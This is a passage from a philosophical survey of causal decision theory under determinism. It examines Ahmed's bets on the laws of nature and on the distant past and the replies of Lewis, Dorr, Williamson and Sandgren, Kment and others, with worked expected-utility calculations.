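The whole margin between her options comes from the cases where L is false, which have only 0.01 of her credence. In every case where L is true, her options tie, because either both would win or both would lose. Her 0.99 confidence in L therefore gives her no reason to endorse it. She denies L despite believing it because, in her model of the world, L can become false whenever she supposes that she acts otherwise.

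If she were certain of L, the two options would tie and CDT would permit either. McNamara points out that CDT requires her to deny L if she gives any credence to the claim that L would be false no matter what she did.

In *Decision-making under determinism*, Wolfgang Schwarz notes that the argument assumes that a false L would still have been false if she had acted differently. He thinks this holds in almost all cases. An exception might be a world that departs from L only once, in the neural firing that leads her to deny L. If she had endorsed L there, L might have been true, in which case she would have won either way. If the one departure instead led her to endorse L, she might have lost either way. There is still no case in which endorsing L would win and denying it would lose, so these exceptions don't help CDT.

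Schwarz also imagines how the agent would defend herself to a colleague who endorsed L on the same evidence. She would have to say that she believes L too, but that L would have been false if she had endorsed it, so she had no way of being right. She could add that he should be grateful to her, because his endorsement would also have been false if she had endorsed L.

Ahmed has an argument that doesn't rely on Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which one might otherwise blame for all this. Williamson and Sandgren quote a principle that he thinks any theory worth calling causal must accept. Suppose that whenever two worlds match in all particular facts causally independent of the agent's choice, the one where she takes option A is at least as good for her as the one where she takes option B. Then it is rational for her to take A when B is the only alternative.

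The principle covers particular facts, such as the state of the distant past, but not general claims such as L. If the scientist endorses L and wins in some world, L is true there. L must then be false in any possible world with the same past where she denies it, so she wins there too. If she endorses L and loses, denying it can't be worse. So denying L is rational according to a principle that doesn't mention counterfactuals.

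### Which hypotheses belong in the table

Lewis's own formula seems to offer a way out. It uses the agent's credences in dependency hypotheses, and the payoff table already suggests two of these, that L is true and that L is false. If she uses those, then:

U(endorse) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

U(deny) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Williamson and Sandgren find this puzzling, since Lewis's formula and the counterfactual formula are supposed to state the same theory. They attribute this to the different hypotheses used in the counterfactual calculation. In the example, she has a credence of 0.891 that both options would win, 0.099 that both would lose, and 0.01 that only denying would win. She gives no credence to the hypothesis that only endorsing would win, although anyone new to the case would take that to be her situation.

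A causalist can therefore get the sensible answer if she can justify using L and its negation as her hypotheses. L is outside her influence, and whether it is true determines which option wins, so it seems to be what Lewis was looking for. But a dependency hypothesis has to specify what would happen if she took each option, and L together with the past excludes one of them. Dorr's account solves this by letting the past differ in its details, but it has the same problem when the bet is about the past.

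McNamara thinks that what a supposition holds fixed depends on the context. On his view, the scientist's decision raises the question of whether L is true, and her suppositions should hold the answer fixed. So if L is true, it is still true in the closest world where she denies it, and she loses. He considers only worlds that she thinks might be actual, so if L and the actual past determine that she endorses L, the world where she denies it must have a different past. Endorsing L is again worth 0.99.

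This makes CDT more flexible, but an agent may now hold L fixed in one decision and let it vary in another, so she needs a way to tell which question each decision raises. For the scientist this is easy, because L is causally independent of her choice, is compatible with either option as far as she knows, and determines which option wins. McNamara accepts that other bets can raise two questions whose answers the agent can't hold fixed together.

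### Impossible worlds

Williamson and Sandgren prefer to hold both the past and the laws fixed, by allowing suppositions to involve impossible worlds. An impossible world is a complete way things could not be, such as one where somebody squares the circle. They take the idea from Daniel Nolan, who finds it odd to say that if he had dropped a cup, the distant past would have been different, and equally odd to say that the laws would have been.

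In the world they have in mind, the past is the same and L is true. Together these entail that the scientist endorses L, but she denies it anyway. Since L is true, she loses the bet.

For this to work, that world must be closer to ours than any possible world in which she denies L. So Williamson and Sandgren follow Nolan in rejecting the principle that possible worlds are always closer to one another than to impossible worlds. They also need to limit how much impossibility there is. Otherwise the closest world in which she denies L might be one where she also endorses it, because that would preserve an actual fact, and denying would again seem to do no worse than endorsing.

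They therefore propose that, other things being equal, each further impossibility makes a world less close. One impossibility allows her to deny L, and events then continue much as they would in a possible world. For example, the journal prints a denial of L, even though L and the past entail that it prints an endorsement.

On this account, endorsing L would win exactly when L is true, and denying it would win exactly when L is false. The scientist can use L and its negation as her hypotheses, and endorsing is worth 0.99. Ahmed's principle about matching worlds no longer applies either, because she loses in some worlds where she denies L that have the same past and laws as a world where she endorses L and wins.

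Like Gallow's reply, this one gives up Closure, one of the four claims that can't all be true. It does so because the supposed world contains L and the past but lacks something they entail.

Schwarz had suggested something similar in 2014, but he worried about how to value such outcomes. If L is still true, the past is still the same and the scientist still denies L, the outcome contains a contradiction. Decision theorists usually assign values to possible worlds, and it isn't clear how to extend those values to contradictory ones. Williamson and Sandgren answer that the value of an impossible world depends on which outcomes hold in it. This works for the scientist because she cares only about being right, and in that world she is wrong.

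It is less clear how the answer works for someone with other values. Suppose that the scientist also wants every event to conform to L. In the impossible world, L is true, but she still makes her denial, which L and the past together rule out, so it is unclear whether she has what she wants. Williamson and Sandgren don't defend any precise ranking of closeness, so she can't use one to work out exactly what else is true in the world she is supposed to evaluate.

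They also discuss a version of the case in which a physicist friend tells her that if L is true, it determines that she won't endorse it. Her credence in L is still 0.99, so on their account of counterfactuals, CDT still values endorsing L at 0.99 and denying it at 0.01. CDT therefore recommends endorsing L, even though she now knows that if she endorses it, it is false and she can't win.

Williamson and Sandgren accept that this is a counterexample to standard CDT. They add a separate rule under which the scientist leaves out any outcome that she knows would violate the actual laws. Endorsing L is then worth 0 and denying it is worth 0.01, which is the right result. So the full reply needs both impossible worlds and a rule for ignoring the ones the scientist knows are impossible.

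### A bet about the actual world

Williamson and Sandgren offer a second reply for those who don't believe in impossible worlds. They suggest that scientists who argue about the laws care about the laws of this world, not the laws there would have been if someone had acted differently. We could therefore read the scientist's bet as a bet on the proposition that the actual world obeys L, which they write as L@. In L@, "the actual world" refers to this world even in a supposition about another one, just as the proper name "Napoleon" still refers to Napoleon when someone asks what would have happened if he had died as a child.

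This changes the result even if we keep Lewis's miracles. Suppose L is true and the scientist endorses L@. If she had denied it, there would have been a miracle, and L would have been false in the supposed world. But the actual world would still obey L, so she would have lost the bet. L@ and its negation can then serve as the dependency hypotheses, and endorsing is again worth 0.99.

The reply needs an account of credence that not everyone accepts. If this world obeys L, then L@ is true at every possible world. On many theories, a proposition is the set of possible worlds where it is true, so L@ has a probability of 1 or 0, and a credence of 0.99 makes no sense. Williamson and Sandgren grant that their reply works only with a theory that allows credences between 0 and 1 for L@.

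They also grant that the scientist would be in an odd position in the supposed world. She would correctly claim that her world doesn't obey L but still lose, because her payoff would depend on the laws of a different world. They think this shows only that it's strange to consider phrases like "the actual world" from someone else's perspective.

The actual-world reading also makes it possible to bet on one's own bet. Suppose an agent can take a bet that costs 10 dollars if she actually takes it and pays 100 dollars if she actually doesn't. If she turns it down, she gets nothing. Let her credence that she will take it be 0.1. CDT then gives:

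U(take the bet) = 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 100 = 89

U(turn it down) = 0

CDT recommends the bet, but anyone who takes it is certain to lose 10 dollars. Williamson and Sandgren also find this absurd, and again need their extra rule to remove the outcome in which she takes the bet without actually taking it.

The scientist's bet may not have these terms. Ahmed returned to bets of this kind in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, and Schwarz (2021) discusses them in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*. While examining a different bet that mentions the actual world, Schwarz asks for a clear statement from the start of which worlds a bet pays in. A bookmaker settling a bet on L would presumably have to look at the laws of the world he was in. In the supposed world those laws don't include L, so he would pay the scientist for denying it. We can stipulate that her bet works this way,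 and then the original problem comes back.

### Whether the bet is a genuine decision

Williamson and Sandgren anticipate the stipulation and reply that the case it describes isn't a genuine decision. They rely on act-state independence, the requirement that the states used to describe a decision would be the same whichever option the agent took. Their slogan is "you can't make a difference to how you can make a difference." Most decisions meet this requirement automatically. For instance, whether an umbrella would keep someone dry doesn't depend on whether she takes it.

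The stipulated bet fails the test. Suppose that L is true and the scientist endorses it. If she had denied L, a miracle would have made it false, so both options would win. But in the world where she denies L, it need not be true that she would have won by endorsing it. The hypothesis that both options would win therefore depends on which option she takes, so it can't be one of the states. According to Williamson and Sandgren, a causalist who uses only possible worlds should conclude that there is no decision here and that CDT gives no advice.

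They don't consider this a serious drawback. On their view, people who think she should endorse L are really thinking of L@, and nobody has strong intuitions about the stranger bet once they understand it. They may be right about people's intuitions, but the scientist still has to write one conclusion or the other.

We could also describe her situation in a way that passes the test, by taking as a state the proposition that in the actual world both options would win, and letting "the actual world" refer to this one throughout. Its truth value would be the same whatever she did, so it satisfies act-state independence, but using it leads CDT back to denying L. Williamson and Sandgren reply that "dependency hypothesis" is a technical term, which causalists are free to define without any such reference to the actual world. They are, but the definition looks rather convenient, because it excludes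 a reference that was allowed when it helped CDT to endorse L and that would now make CDT deny L.

Elga adds that their argument covers only a limited range of hypotheses, because it assumes that each hypothesis determines a unique outcome for each option and that counterfactuals involve miracles. He doubts that a wider search would find hypotheses that fit both this case and a related bet on the past.

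Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that the scientist should surely endorse L. But in his 2021 post, he is tempted to say, for a reason other than act-state independence, that there is no fact of the matter about what she should do. He thinks CDT should rely on a way of supposing that an option is taken, and that this kind of supposition may be undefined for the propositions in the bet.

Brian Skyrms's version of CDT shows how this could happen. It uses the chance of each outcome conditional on an option, which one normally calculates by dividing the chance that both occur by the chance of the option. If L and the past determine that the scientist endorses L, then the chance that she denies it is zero. The chance that she would lose if she denied it is therefore

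Ch(lose | deny) = Ch(lose and deny) / Ch(deny) = 0 / 0

which is undefined. We could instead treat conditional chances as basic, and stipulate that if L is true, the chance of losing given a denial is 1. Schwarz considered this in 2014 and noticed a problem with combining it with Skyrms's own analysis. Skyrms derives conditional chances from credences over possible worlds, so the chance would have to come from worlds where L is true and the scientist denies it. Those worlds have a different past, so the analysis would end up giving the past the role that Dorr gives it.

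McNamara thinks that giving no recommendation in this case is an even worse problem for a decision theory than giving the wrong one. The lack of a recommendation also matters for free will. In his manuscript *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed assumes that an agent acts freely only if CDT should recommend what she does. If he is right, and if CDT should give the scientist no recommendation, then she isn't free. This fits his 2013 claim that CDT can escape the counterexample only through a change that entails incompatibilism, the view that nobody acts freely in a deterministic world. A causalist who thinks that people can act freely in such a world has to reject Ahmed's assumption and accept that someone can choose freely when there is no right answer about what to choose.

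### Influence over the laws

One can also accept CDT's recommendation. Schwarz reports that James Joyce considers the reply that the bet isn't a proper decision, but ends up defending the choice to deny L. Adam Bales offers a reason why letting L vary might not be a mistake. Elga reports that Bales has some sympathy with the view that if determinism is true, a person's present choice causally influences which laws hold. That view relies on the Humean account, on which laws are the best summary of everything that happens and don't govern it.

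Lewis held such a view. He defined the laws as the axioms of the true system that best combines simplicity with strength, which is roughly how informative the system is about the world. The scientist's choice is one of the events that the system has to fit. If she had denied L after the same past, L would have had an exception. It would then not have been a law, because a system with a false axiom can't be the best true system. This isn't mysterious, since the laws on this view only summarize what happens, and she wouldn't have had to overpower anything for the summary to be different.

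A school's record of perfect attendance is similar. Each pupil's presence is part of what makes the record perfect, and any pupil can spoil it by staying at home. If the scientist has this kind of influence over L, she doesn't violate the causal betting principle by denying L, because the principle applies only to someone who has no influence. Elga describes her as certain that she has none, but she would then be wrong about the nature of laws.

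But a pupil who bets against the attendance record can guarantee a win by staying at home, and the scientist can't do anything like this. Even if she denies L, her credence that L is true is still 0.99. If a hundred scientists in her position denied theories as well supported as hers, we should expect about ninety-nine to be wrong. If L is true, L and the past determined whatever she does, and only the option she doesn't take would have made L false.

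The same conclusion follows from CDT's own calculations. If L is true, her options tie, so her supposed influence over L removes her reason to endorse L but doesn't give her a reason to prefer denying it. The advantage of denying L comes only from cases where L is false whatever she does.

A causalist might object that this judges the scientist's influence by how well people who make her choice usually do, as EDT would. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem usually end up with less money, but causalists don't think this makes their choice wrong. The scientist who wrongly denies L can likewise point out that she would have lost by endorsing it. The important difference is that someone who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty can say it would have been empty whatever she chose, while the scientist would have lost by endorsing L only because L, which was true, would then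 have been false.

Combining the Humean account with Lewis's miracles raises a further problem. Lewis's reply to the consequence argument relied on the point that an act neither is the miracle nor causes it. So even in the supposed world, her denial doesn't make L false. A Humean might say that the exception is the whole transition from the past to her act, not just the miracle that begins it. But the influence this account attributes to the agent would still depend on something that happens before she decides.

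Christopher Hitchcock's approach avoids calling this influence causal. Elga describes him as distinguishing CDT in the strict sense from a theory based on non-backtracking counterfactual dependence. Under the second theory, an agent should consider everything that would be different if she acted differently, whether or not her act would cause the difference. Someone who accepts this theory could say that L depends counterfactually on the scientist's choice, and that this is enough to justify denying L.

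This is close to existing theories. Gallow argues that every major version of CDT except Skyrms's has been explicitly counterfactual, and that Skyrms accepted a counterfactual version of his. Ahmed objects that a theory that relies on non-causal dependence doesn't deserve to be called causal. Schwarz replies that many people accept CDT because of Newcomb's problem, or because they think we should compare what would happen under each option, and that neither reason requires a particular view about causation.

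He does worry about what such dependence could justify, and raises this worry against Dorr's version of CDT, which lets the past depend on the choice. If an agent takes an option because something good about the distant past would then be true, the good thing still wouldn't be a result of her choice, so it's unclear why it should count in favour of that option. The same worry applies to the laws. If L were false, the scientist's denial would be correct, but L wouldn't be false because she denied it.

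## Betting on the distant past

An agent can also bet on the past. Ahmed describes such a bet in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, and he published a version of the argument in 2014. Billie tells Suzie that he has a proposition, P, written on a slip of paper in his pocket. She must now either raise her hand or lower it. Both movements place a bet on P, at different odds:

| | P is true | P is false |
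|---|---|---|
| Raise the hand | she wins 10 dollars | she loses 1 dollar |
| Lower the hand | she wins 1 dollar | she loses 10 dollars |

Billie also tells Suzie that P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. Suzie believes him, is certain of determinism, and cares only about the money.

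On Lewis's account, the distant past would have been the same whichever way she moved her hand. As in the bet on L@, "the actual laws" always means this world's laws. So P would keep its truth value too, and if her credence in P is p, causal decision theory (CDT) uses p for both options:

U(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(lower) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising her hand is 9 dollars better than lowering it, whatever p is. But if she raises it, the past and the laws didn't determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses a dollar. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins a dollar. She can work this out in advance, so evidential decision theory (EDT) values raising at −1 and lowering at 1, and recommends lowering.

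Suzie could win the 10 dollars only if P were true and her hand went up anyway, which would violate the laws of nature. Ahmed concludes that by raising her hand she is in effect betting, at ten to one, that a law of nature will fail in the next five minutes, although she is certain that none will. He compares this to a tennis bet in which an oracle says that Federer will win 95 per cent of his future matches against Nadal, but that Nadal will win all of those on clay. If the next match is on clay, it would be foolish to back Federer because of the 95 per cent. Ahmed thinks a follower of CDT makes a similar mistake, because she compares her options across many possible worlds when she already knows how each would turn out in the actual one.

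Ahmed argues that a causalist can't correct the table by crossing out the two outcomes that can't happen unless she changes CDT itself. Before Suzie decides, she has some credence that P is true and that she will lower her hand. On the standard reading of counterfactuals, this is also her credence that she would win 10 dollars if she raised it, and CDT multiplies the 10 dollars by that credence.

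Another reply is that Suzie does influence the past. Peter Menzies and Huw Price hold that one thing depends causally on another if the two would remain correlated when a free agent directly manipulated the second. Suzie's hand and P would remain correlated in this way, so on their theory she can make P true by lowering her hand, and CDT recommends that she does. Ahmed doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation. But he allows that someone who accepts it could instead conclude from his argument that if CDT is true, everything we do influences the distant past.

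### What the slip of paper says

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, argues that the exact wording of P matters a lot. Ahmed first introduces P as the claim that the past is such as to cause Suzie to lower her hand. On this reading, P is true only if she lowers her hand, so she can make it false by raising it. P is therefore under her control, and CDT agrees that she should lower her hand.

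Ahmed's more careful wording mentions the laws of the actual world. Schwarz illustrates the problem with this wording using the sentence "everything is just as it actually is". Suppose someone can bet on this sentence, winning 1 dollar if it is true and losing 10 if it is false, or bet against it, winning 10 dollars if it is false and losing 1 if it is true. She apparently can't lose by betting on it. But if she had bet against it, her bet would have been different from how it actually is, so she would have won 10 dollars. CDT therefore seems to recommend betting against a logical truth.

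Schwarz's explanation is that the sentence expresses two propositions. One is trivial and true in every world. The other is true only in this world, and betting on it would usually be a terrible idea because the bettor would need to know exactly which world she was in. We think of the trivial proposition when we hear about the bet, but we switch to the other one when we ask what would have happened. He thinks the same switch happens with P. Read naturally, "the actual laws and the past determine that she lowers her hand" is equivalent to Ahmed's first version, so Suzie again controls whether it is true.

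Ahmed states how to evaluate P in other possible worlds, and he sees nothing incoherent in such a bet. Schwarz argues that our confidence that Suzie should lower her hand may come from the reading Ahmed has ruled out.

In his book, Ahmed instead names a particular system of laws, S, and P is the proposition that S and the state of the world long ago together entail that the agent lowers her hand. Whether P is true depends only on the distant past. Schwarz would prefer to replace P with a long list of exact past states, so that nobody confuses it with the other versions.

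He also asks how Billie would settle the bet. Ahmed suggests that Billie could look at Suzie's hand. But then Suzie's winnings depend on her hand and not on what happened 10 million years ago, and since she controls her hand, under CDT she should lower it. Ahmed responds by dropping the bet and describing an agent who strongly wants P to be true and also likes raising her hand. This removes the problem but weakens one of his arguments for lowering the hand, that a bookmaker could take a dollar from Suzie every time she raised it. To collect the dollar, the bookmaker would have to find out that P was false, and the obvious way to do that is to look at her hand.

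### How close this is to Newcomb's problem

We can describe Suzie's payoffs the same way as this agent's preferences. Her payoff starts at −10, increases by 11 if P is true, and increases by 9 if she raises her hand. This gives all four numbers in the table. Newcomb's problem has the same form. The payoff starts at zero, increases by 1,000,000 if the million is in the opaque box, and increases by 1,000 if the agent takes both boxes. Raising her hand corresponds to taking both boxes, and P corresponds to the million being in the opaque box.

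Schwarz therefore sees P as, in effect, a prediction that Suzie will lower her hand. It would be good news if the distant past contained this prediction, but she can't do anything about that. All she controls is whether she gets the extra benefit of raising her hand, so he is inclined to think she should raise it. He doesn't have strong intuitions about the case, but he doesn't think it is a serious threat to CDT, whereas he thinks the bet on the laws is.

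Ahmed anticipated the comparison. He says that many thoughtful people would take both boxes even if the predictor were certain to be right, but that everyone he asked about Suzie, in seminars and in pubs, thought she should lower her hand. The causalists among them agreed, but denied that CDT says otherwise. Schwarz's reaction shows that the agreement isn't universal, and if he's right about the wording, some of those people may have been judging a bet that Suzie controls. Ahmed also argues that CDT ought to give good advice to the many sensible people who believe both that determinism is true and that they make free choices, whereas an infallible predictor is easy to dismiss as science fiction.

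Ahmed adds that giving up determinism doesn't solve the causalist's problem. Let Q describe the distant past, and suppose that chancy laws make Suzie 80 per cent confident that she will lower her hand if Q is true and raise it if Q is false. Raising her hand wins 3 dollars if Q is true and loses 1 dollar if Q is false. Lowering it wins 1 dollar if Q is true and loses 3 dollars if Q is false. CDT rates raising 2 dollars higher whatever her credence in Q. But if Q is false in 80 per cent of cases where people raise their hands, and true in 80 per cent of cases where they lower them, those who raise their hands will lose 20 cents on average (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1) and those who lower them will win 20 cents on average.

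But a causalist can easily reply that this is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time, and that she already accepts that people who take both boxes usually end up with less money. If the original case is any worse for CDT, it must be because Suzie is certain that two of the outcomes would break a law.

### Whether Suzie has anything to decide

James Joyce, reviewing Ahmed's book in 2016, argued that cases like Suzie's don't involve genuine decisions. His reason, quoted in Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), is that whatever such an agent does, she "could not have done otherwise, and perforce, could not have done better". If he is right, the likeness to Newcomb's problem is superficial, and CDT can't give Suzie bad advice because she has no choice to make.

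According to Joyce, people in a deterministic world can still make decisions, but whether someone counts as making one depends on how we describe the decision. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to consider only whether it will rain, and she can take it or leave it either way. Suzie's winnings depend on P, so she has to consider whether P is true, and only one movement of her hand is compatible with each answer. Joyce argues that when Suzie deliberates in these terms, she is only trying to find out what she will do.

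Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes how Joyce treats an agent who is very confident, but not certain, that determinism is true. On Joyce's view, the agent has no real choice if determinism is true, so she should consider only what would happen if it is false. In that case, both movements are compatible with the past and the laws, and raising her hand is 9 dollars better, as before. Joyce therefore defends CDT's recommendation for this agent.

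Sandgren and Williamson don't see why caring about P should turn a decision into something else. Suzie doesn't know which movement the past has determined, so she can think of both as open to her, just as the person with the umbrella can. They also describe a choice between two options, A and B, with three possible states of the world. The first determines that the agent takes B, and the other two determine that she takes A:

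| | State 1 (determines B) | State 2 (determines A) | State 3 (determines A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Option B | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is practically certain of state 2, and Ian is practically certain of state 3. It seems Barbara should take B and Ian should take A. If neither has a decision to make, we have no advice for either, even though they disagree about whether A would lose 100 or win 200.

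In Kment's counterexample, an agent who is almost certain that determinism is true chooses between betting on determinism and betting on indeterminism. If she bets on determinism, she wins a million dollars if it is true and nothing if it is false. If she bets on indeterminism, she loses a million dollars if determinism is true and wins 1 dollar if it is false. If she follows Joyce in setting determinism aside, she'll bet on indeterminism to win 1 dollar. This is a worse recommendation than the one Joyce was defending, and it's hard to see how to avoid it while ignoring the deterministic possibilities.

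### Leaving out outcomes that would break a law

Sandgren and Williamson prefer to keep Suzie's decision and ignore only some of its outcomes. Their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, is the source of the extra rule that they added for the bet on the laws, and it has three steps:

1. For each option, find the dependency hypotheses under which taking that option would violate the actual laws, and leave out those outcomes.
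2. Work out the agent's credences in the remaining hypotheses, conditional on none of the excluded ones being true.
3. Use these credences to calculate the option's expected utility as CDT does, and choose the option with the highest result.

If D is the claim that one of the hypotheses excluded for option A is true, the formula is

U(A) = Σ Cr(K | not D) × V(A & K)

The excluded hypotheses can be different for each option. In Suzie's case, raising her hand if P is true would violate the laws, and so would lowering it if P is false. This leaves one outcome for each movement:

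U(raise) = Cr(P is false | P is false) × (−1) = −1

U(lower) = Cr(P is true | P is true) × 1 = 1

So Suzie should lower her hand. Sandgren and Williamson explain the reasoning with an agent called Simone, who can accept or refuse a bet on a claim H about the past. If she accepts, she wins a car worth 10,000 dollars if H is true and loses 10 dollars if it is false. She is 99 per cent sure of H, but she knows that H and the laws determine that she won't accept. Under CDT, the expected value of accepting is 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = 9,899.90 dollars. Yet if she does accept, H is false and she loses 10 dollars. Even if it is true that she would win a car if she accepted, Sandgren and Williamson say that this is irrelevant to her decision. She could win it only if the laws were different, so accepting in the hope of winning would be wishful thinking.

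Their theory also handles cases where the past only narrows down the options:

| | State 1 (rules out A) | State 2 (rules out B) | State 3 (rules out C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Option C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each state leaves the agent two options, so even Joyce should accept that the agent has a decision to make. If the agent is confident that state 1 holds, CDT tells her to take A for the 100, but she can get the 100 only in state 1, which rules A out. If we leave out the unlawful outcomes, A is worth 0, and B and C are worth 10 each.

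Sandgren and Williamson deny that their theory is a version of EDT. The agent leaves out an outcome because of what she believes the laws allow, not because her act would be evidence against it. In most decisions she doesn't know which outcomes would break a law, so she leaves nothing out and the theory agrees with CDT. They therefore expect her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, accepts that Selective CDT deals with Ahmed's counterexamples and allows for decisions in a deterministic world, but doubts that it always recommends taking both boxes. This doubt arises in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct prediction. Taking both boxes and finding the million would then break a law, and so would taking one box and finding it empty.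 Selective CDT leaves out these outcomes, which makes one box worth $1,000,000 and both boxes worth $1,000, so it recommends taking one. But the million is still either there or not, and taking both boxes would still add $1,000.

Few agents are certain that an outcome would break a law, so it matters how sure they must be before leaving it out. Suppose Suzie is only 99 per cent sure that P determines that she lowers her hand, and 99 per cent sure that P's falsity determines that she raises it. Sandgren and Williamson consider three possible rules. If she needs to be certain, she can't leave anything out, and she should raise her hand after all. If high confidence is enough, she should lower it, but then a tiny change in her confidence can reverse the recommendation. If she needs to know that an outcome would break a law, the recommendation depends on other facts about her beliefs, including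 how she came to have them.

They don't choose between these rules. They suggest there might be no sharp threshold, and that if someone is 98 per cent confident that taking both boxes and winning the larger sum would break a law, it may be indeterminate whether she should take both. This is a significant concession, because the usual argument for taking both boxes doesn't depend on why the predictor is reliable.

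Kment objects that Selective CDT can still go wrong when the agent is certain. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday, out of Suzie's sight, with a 60 per cent chance of tails. If she raises her hand, she wins a dollar if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, she wins a dollar if P is true and the coin landed tails. With either movement she can win or lose without breaking a law, so Kment takes Selective CDT to leave nothing out and agree with CDT:

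U(raise) = p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.6p + 0.4

U(lower) = 0.6p

But if she raises her hand, P is false, and she wins only if the coin landed heads (probability 0.4). If she lowers it, P is true, and she wins only if the coin landed tails (probability 0.6). Sandgren and Williamson exclude combinations of an act and a hypothesis, so they could exclude raising her hand when P is true and the coin landed tails. This would change the numbers but not the ranking. If p is 0.5, raising is worth 4/7 and lowering 3/7. They still couldn't separate the cases where the coin landed heads and P is true from those where it landed heads and P is false, because Suzie's options have the same results in both.

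### Assuming that the option is possible

Kment's own theory starts from the facts that are causally unaffected by the agent's decision. These include the laws and, unless there is backwards causation, the whole past. He thinks she should never suppose that any of these facts are different, because imagining a better past or more convenient laws is also a kind of wishful thinking. If determinism is true, however, only one of her options is compatible with all of them. So he proposes that she evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them:

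U(A) = Σ Cr(b | A is possible) × V(A & b)

Here b ranges over complete descriptions of what the unaffected facts might be, and "A is possible" means that A is compatible with the unaffected facts, whatever they are. Kment's reason for the assumption is that an option has a definite value only if some possible world contains both the option and all these facts. If the agent isn't sure such a world exists, she should estimate the option's value supposing that one does.

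Raising her hand is possible for Suzie only if P is false, in which case she loses a dollar. Lowering it is possible only if P is true, in which case she wins one. The values are again −1 and 1, so she should lower her hand. In the coin version, raising is worth 0.4 and lowering 0.6. The same rule works for the scientist who is 99 per cent sure of L. If learning that an option is possible wouldn't change her credence in L, endorsing L is worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01. Kment considers this an advantage over Sandgren and Williamson, who need separate changes to CDT for the two bets.

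But the rule can also tell the scientist to deny a theory she believes. Suppose that she divides her credence as follows:

- 0.6 that L is true and, with the past, determines that she denies it
- 0.1 that L is true and, with the past, determines that she endorses it
- 0.3 that L is false and the laws are chancy, with a one in seven chance that she endorses L

Her credence in L is 0.7, and it would stay at 0.7 whichever option she learned she would take. Endorsing L is possible only in the second and third cases, where L has a probability of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Denying L is possible in the first and third, where the probability that L is false is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. So according to Kment's rule, she should deny L, which he finds plausible on reflection. However, if a hundred scientists in her position denied L, we should expect seventy of them to be wrong, and a similar result is why CDT's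 advice about the laws looked so bad.

His theory also changes what an agent should do in Newcomb's problem. If she is certain that the unaffected facts determine her choice, an option is possible only if she takes it, so his rule gives the same values as EDT and she should take one box, even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. If she is certain that the unaffected facts leave both options open, the rule matches CDT and she should take both boxes.

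Between these extremes, Kment says that the answer depends on her credences. Suppose that her credence in determinism is 0.2, that she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor is 99 per cent reliable whether or not determinism is true. Taking one box is possible if determinism is false, which has a probability of 0.8, or if it is true and she takes one box, which has a probability of 0.1. On the assumption that taking one box is possible, her credence in determinism is therefore 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and the same goes for taking both:

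U(one box) = 1/9 × 990,000 + 8/9 × 500,000 ≈ 554,000

U(both boxes) = 1/9 × 11,000 + 8/9 × 501,000 ≈ 447,000

With these numbers, she should take one box if her credence in determinism is more than about 0.2 per cent. So a causalist who adopts Kment's theory to deal with Suzie can rarely take both boxes unless she is almost certain that determinism is false.

Kment discusses a related objection about a sudden jump in the values of the options. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and is certain that the unaffected facts give one of these choices a chance of 0.99. Taking one box is then worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000, and these values stay the same if the chance is 0.999 or 0.9999. But if she becomes certain that the facts determine her choice, the values change to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising because her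 credence about the million, on the assumption that each option is possible, changes just as suddenly. This explains the jump, but it may not satisfy someone who thinks the difference between 0.9999 and 1 shouldn't matter so much.

### Betting against a past one is sure of

On Dorr's view, the laws would have been the same if Suzie had acted differently, and the past would have been slightly different. So P would have been true if she had lowered her hand and false if she had raised it. When CDT is combined with this view, lowering has a value of 1 and raising has a value of −1, without a rule about which outcomes to ignore. Under the same combination, the scientist should endorse L.

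Williamson and Sandgren reply with Betting on History, a bet that poses a problem for Dorr. A scientist who is certain of determinism must endorse or deny H, the claim that the universe was once in a particular state. As with the bet on L, her evidence supports H, she is almost sure of it, and she cares only about being right.

The calculation is the same as for L on Lewis's account, except that a different choice would now require a different past instead of different laws. If H is true, H and the laws determine what she writes, and H would have been false if she had written the opposite. So either both options would win or both would lose. If H is false, only denying it would win, assuming that it would be false whichever option she took. If she is 99 per cent sure of H and, independently, 90 per cent sure that she will endorse it, CDT again values endorsing at 0.891 and denying at 0.901.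 So according to CDT she should deny H.

Selective CDT can't correct this on its own, because the agent doesn't know which option H determines and so has no outcome to leave out. Kment's rule gives the sensible answer if learning that an option is possible wouldn't change her credence in H.

Dorr's answer, which Williamson and Sandgren discuss, is that the past would differ only in tiny details, which hardly anyone tries to discover. The same answer separated Lavinia from Frank. Dorr's view therefore causes no trouble for a scientist who bets that the early universe was hot and dense, since this would have been true whichever option she took. H must be so exact that, together with the laws, it determines which word she writes billions of years later, and no real experiment could support a claim like that.

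Williamson and Sandgren answer that this defends how we talk but doesn't address their objection, which is about how we should bet. An agent who bets money against H will almost certainly lose it, even if the defence is right about ordinary speech. They add that an unrealistic example is still a fair test, because causalists themselves rely on Newcomb's problem, which is also unrealistic.

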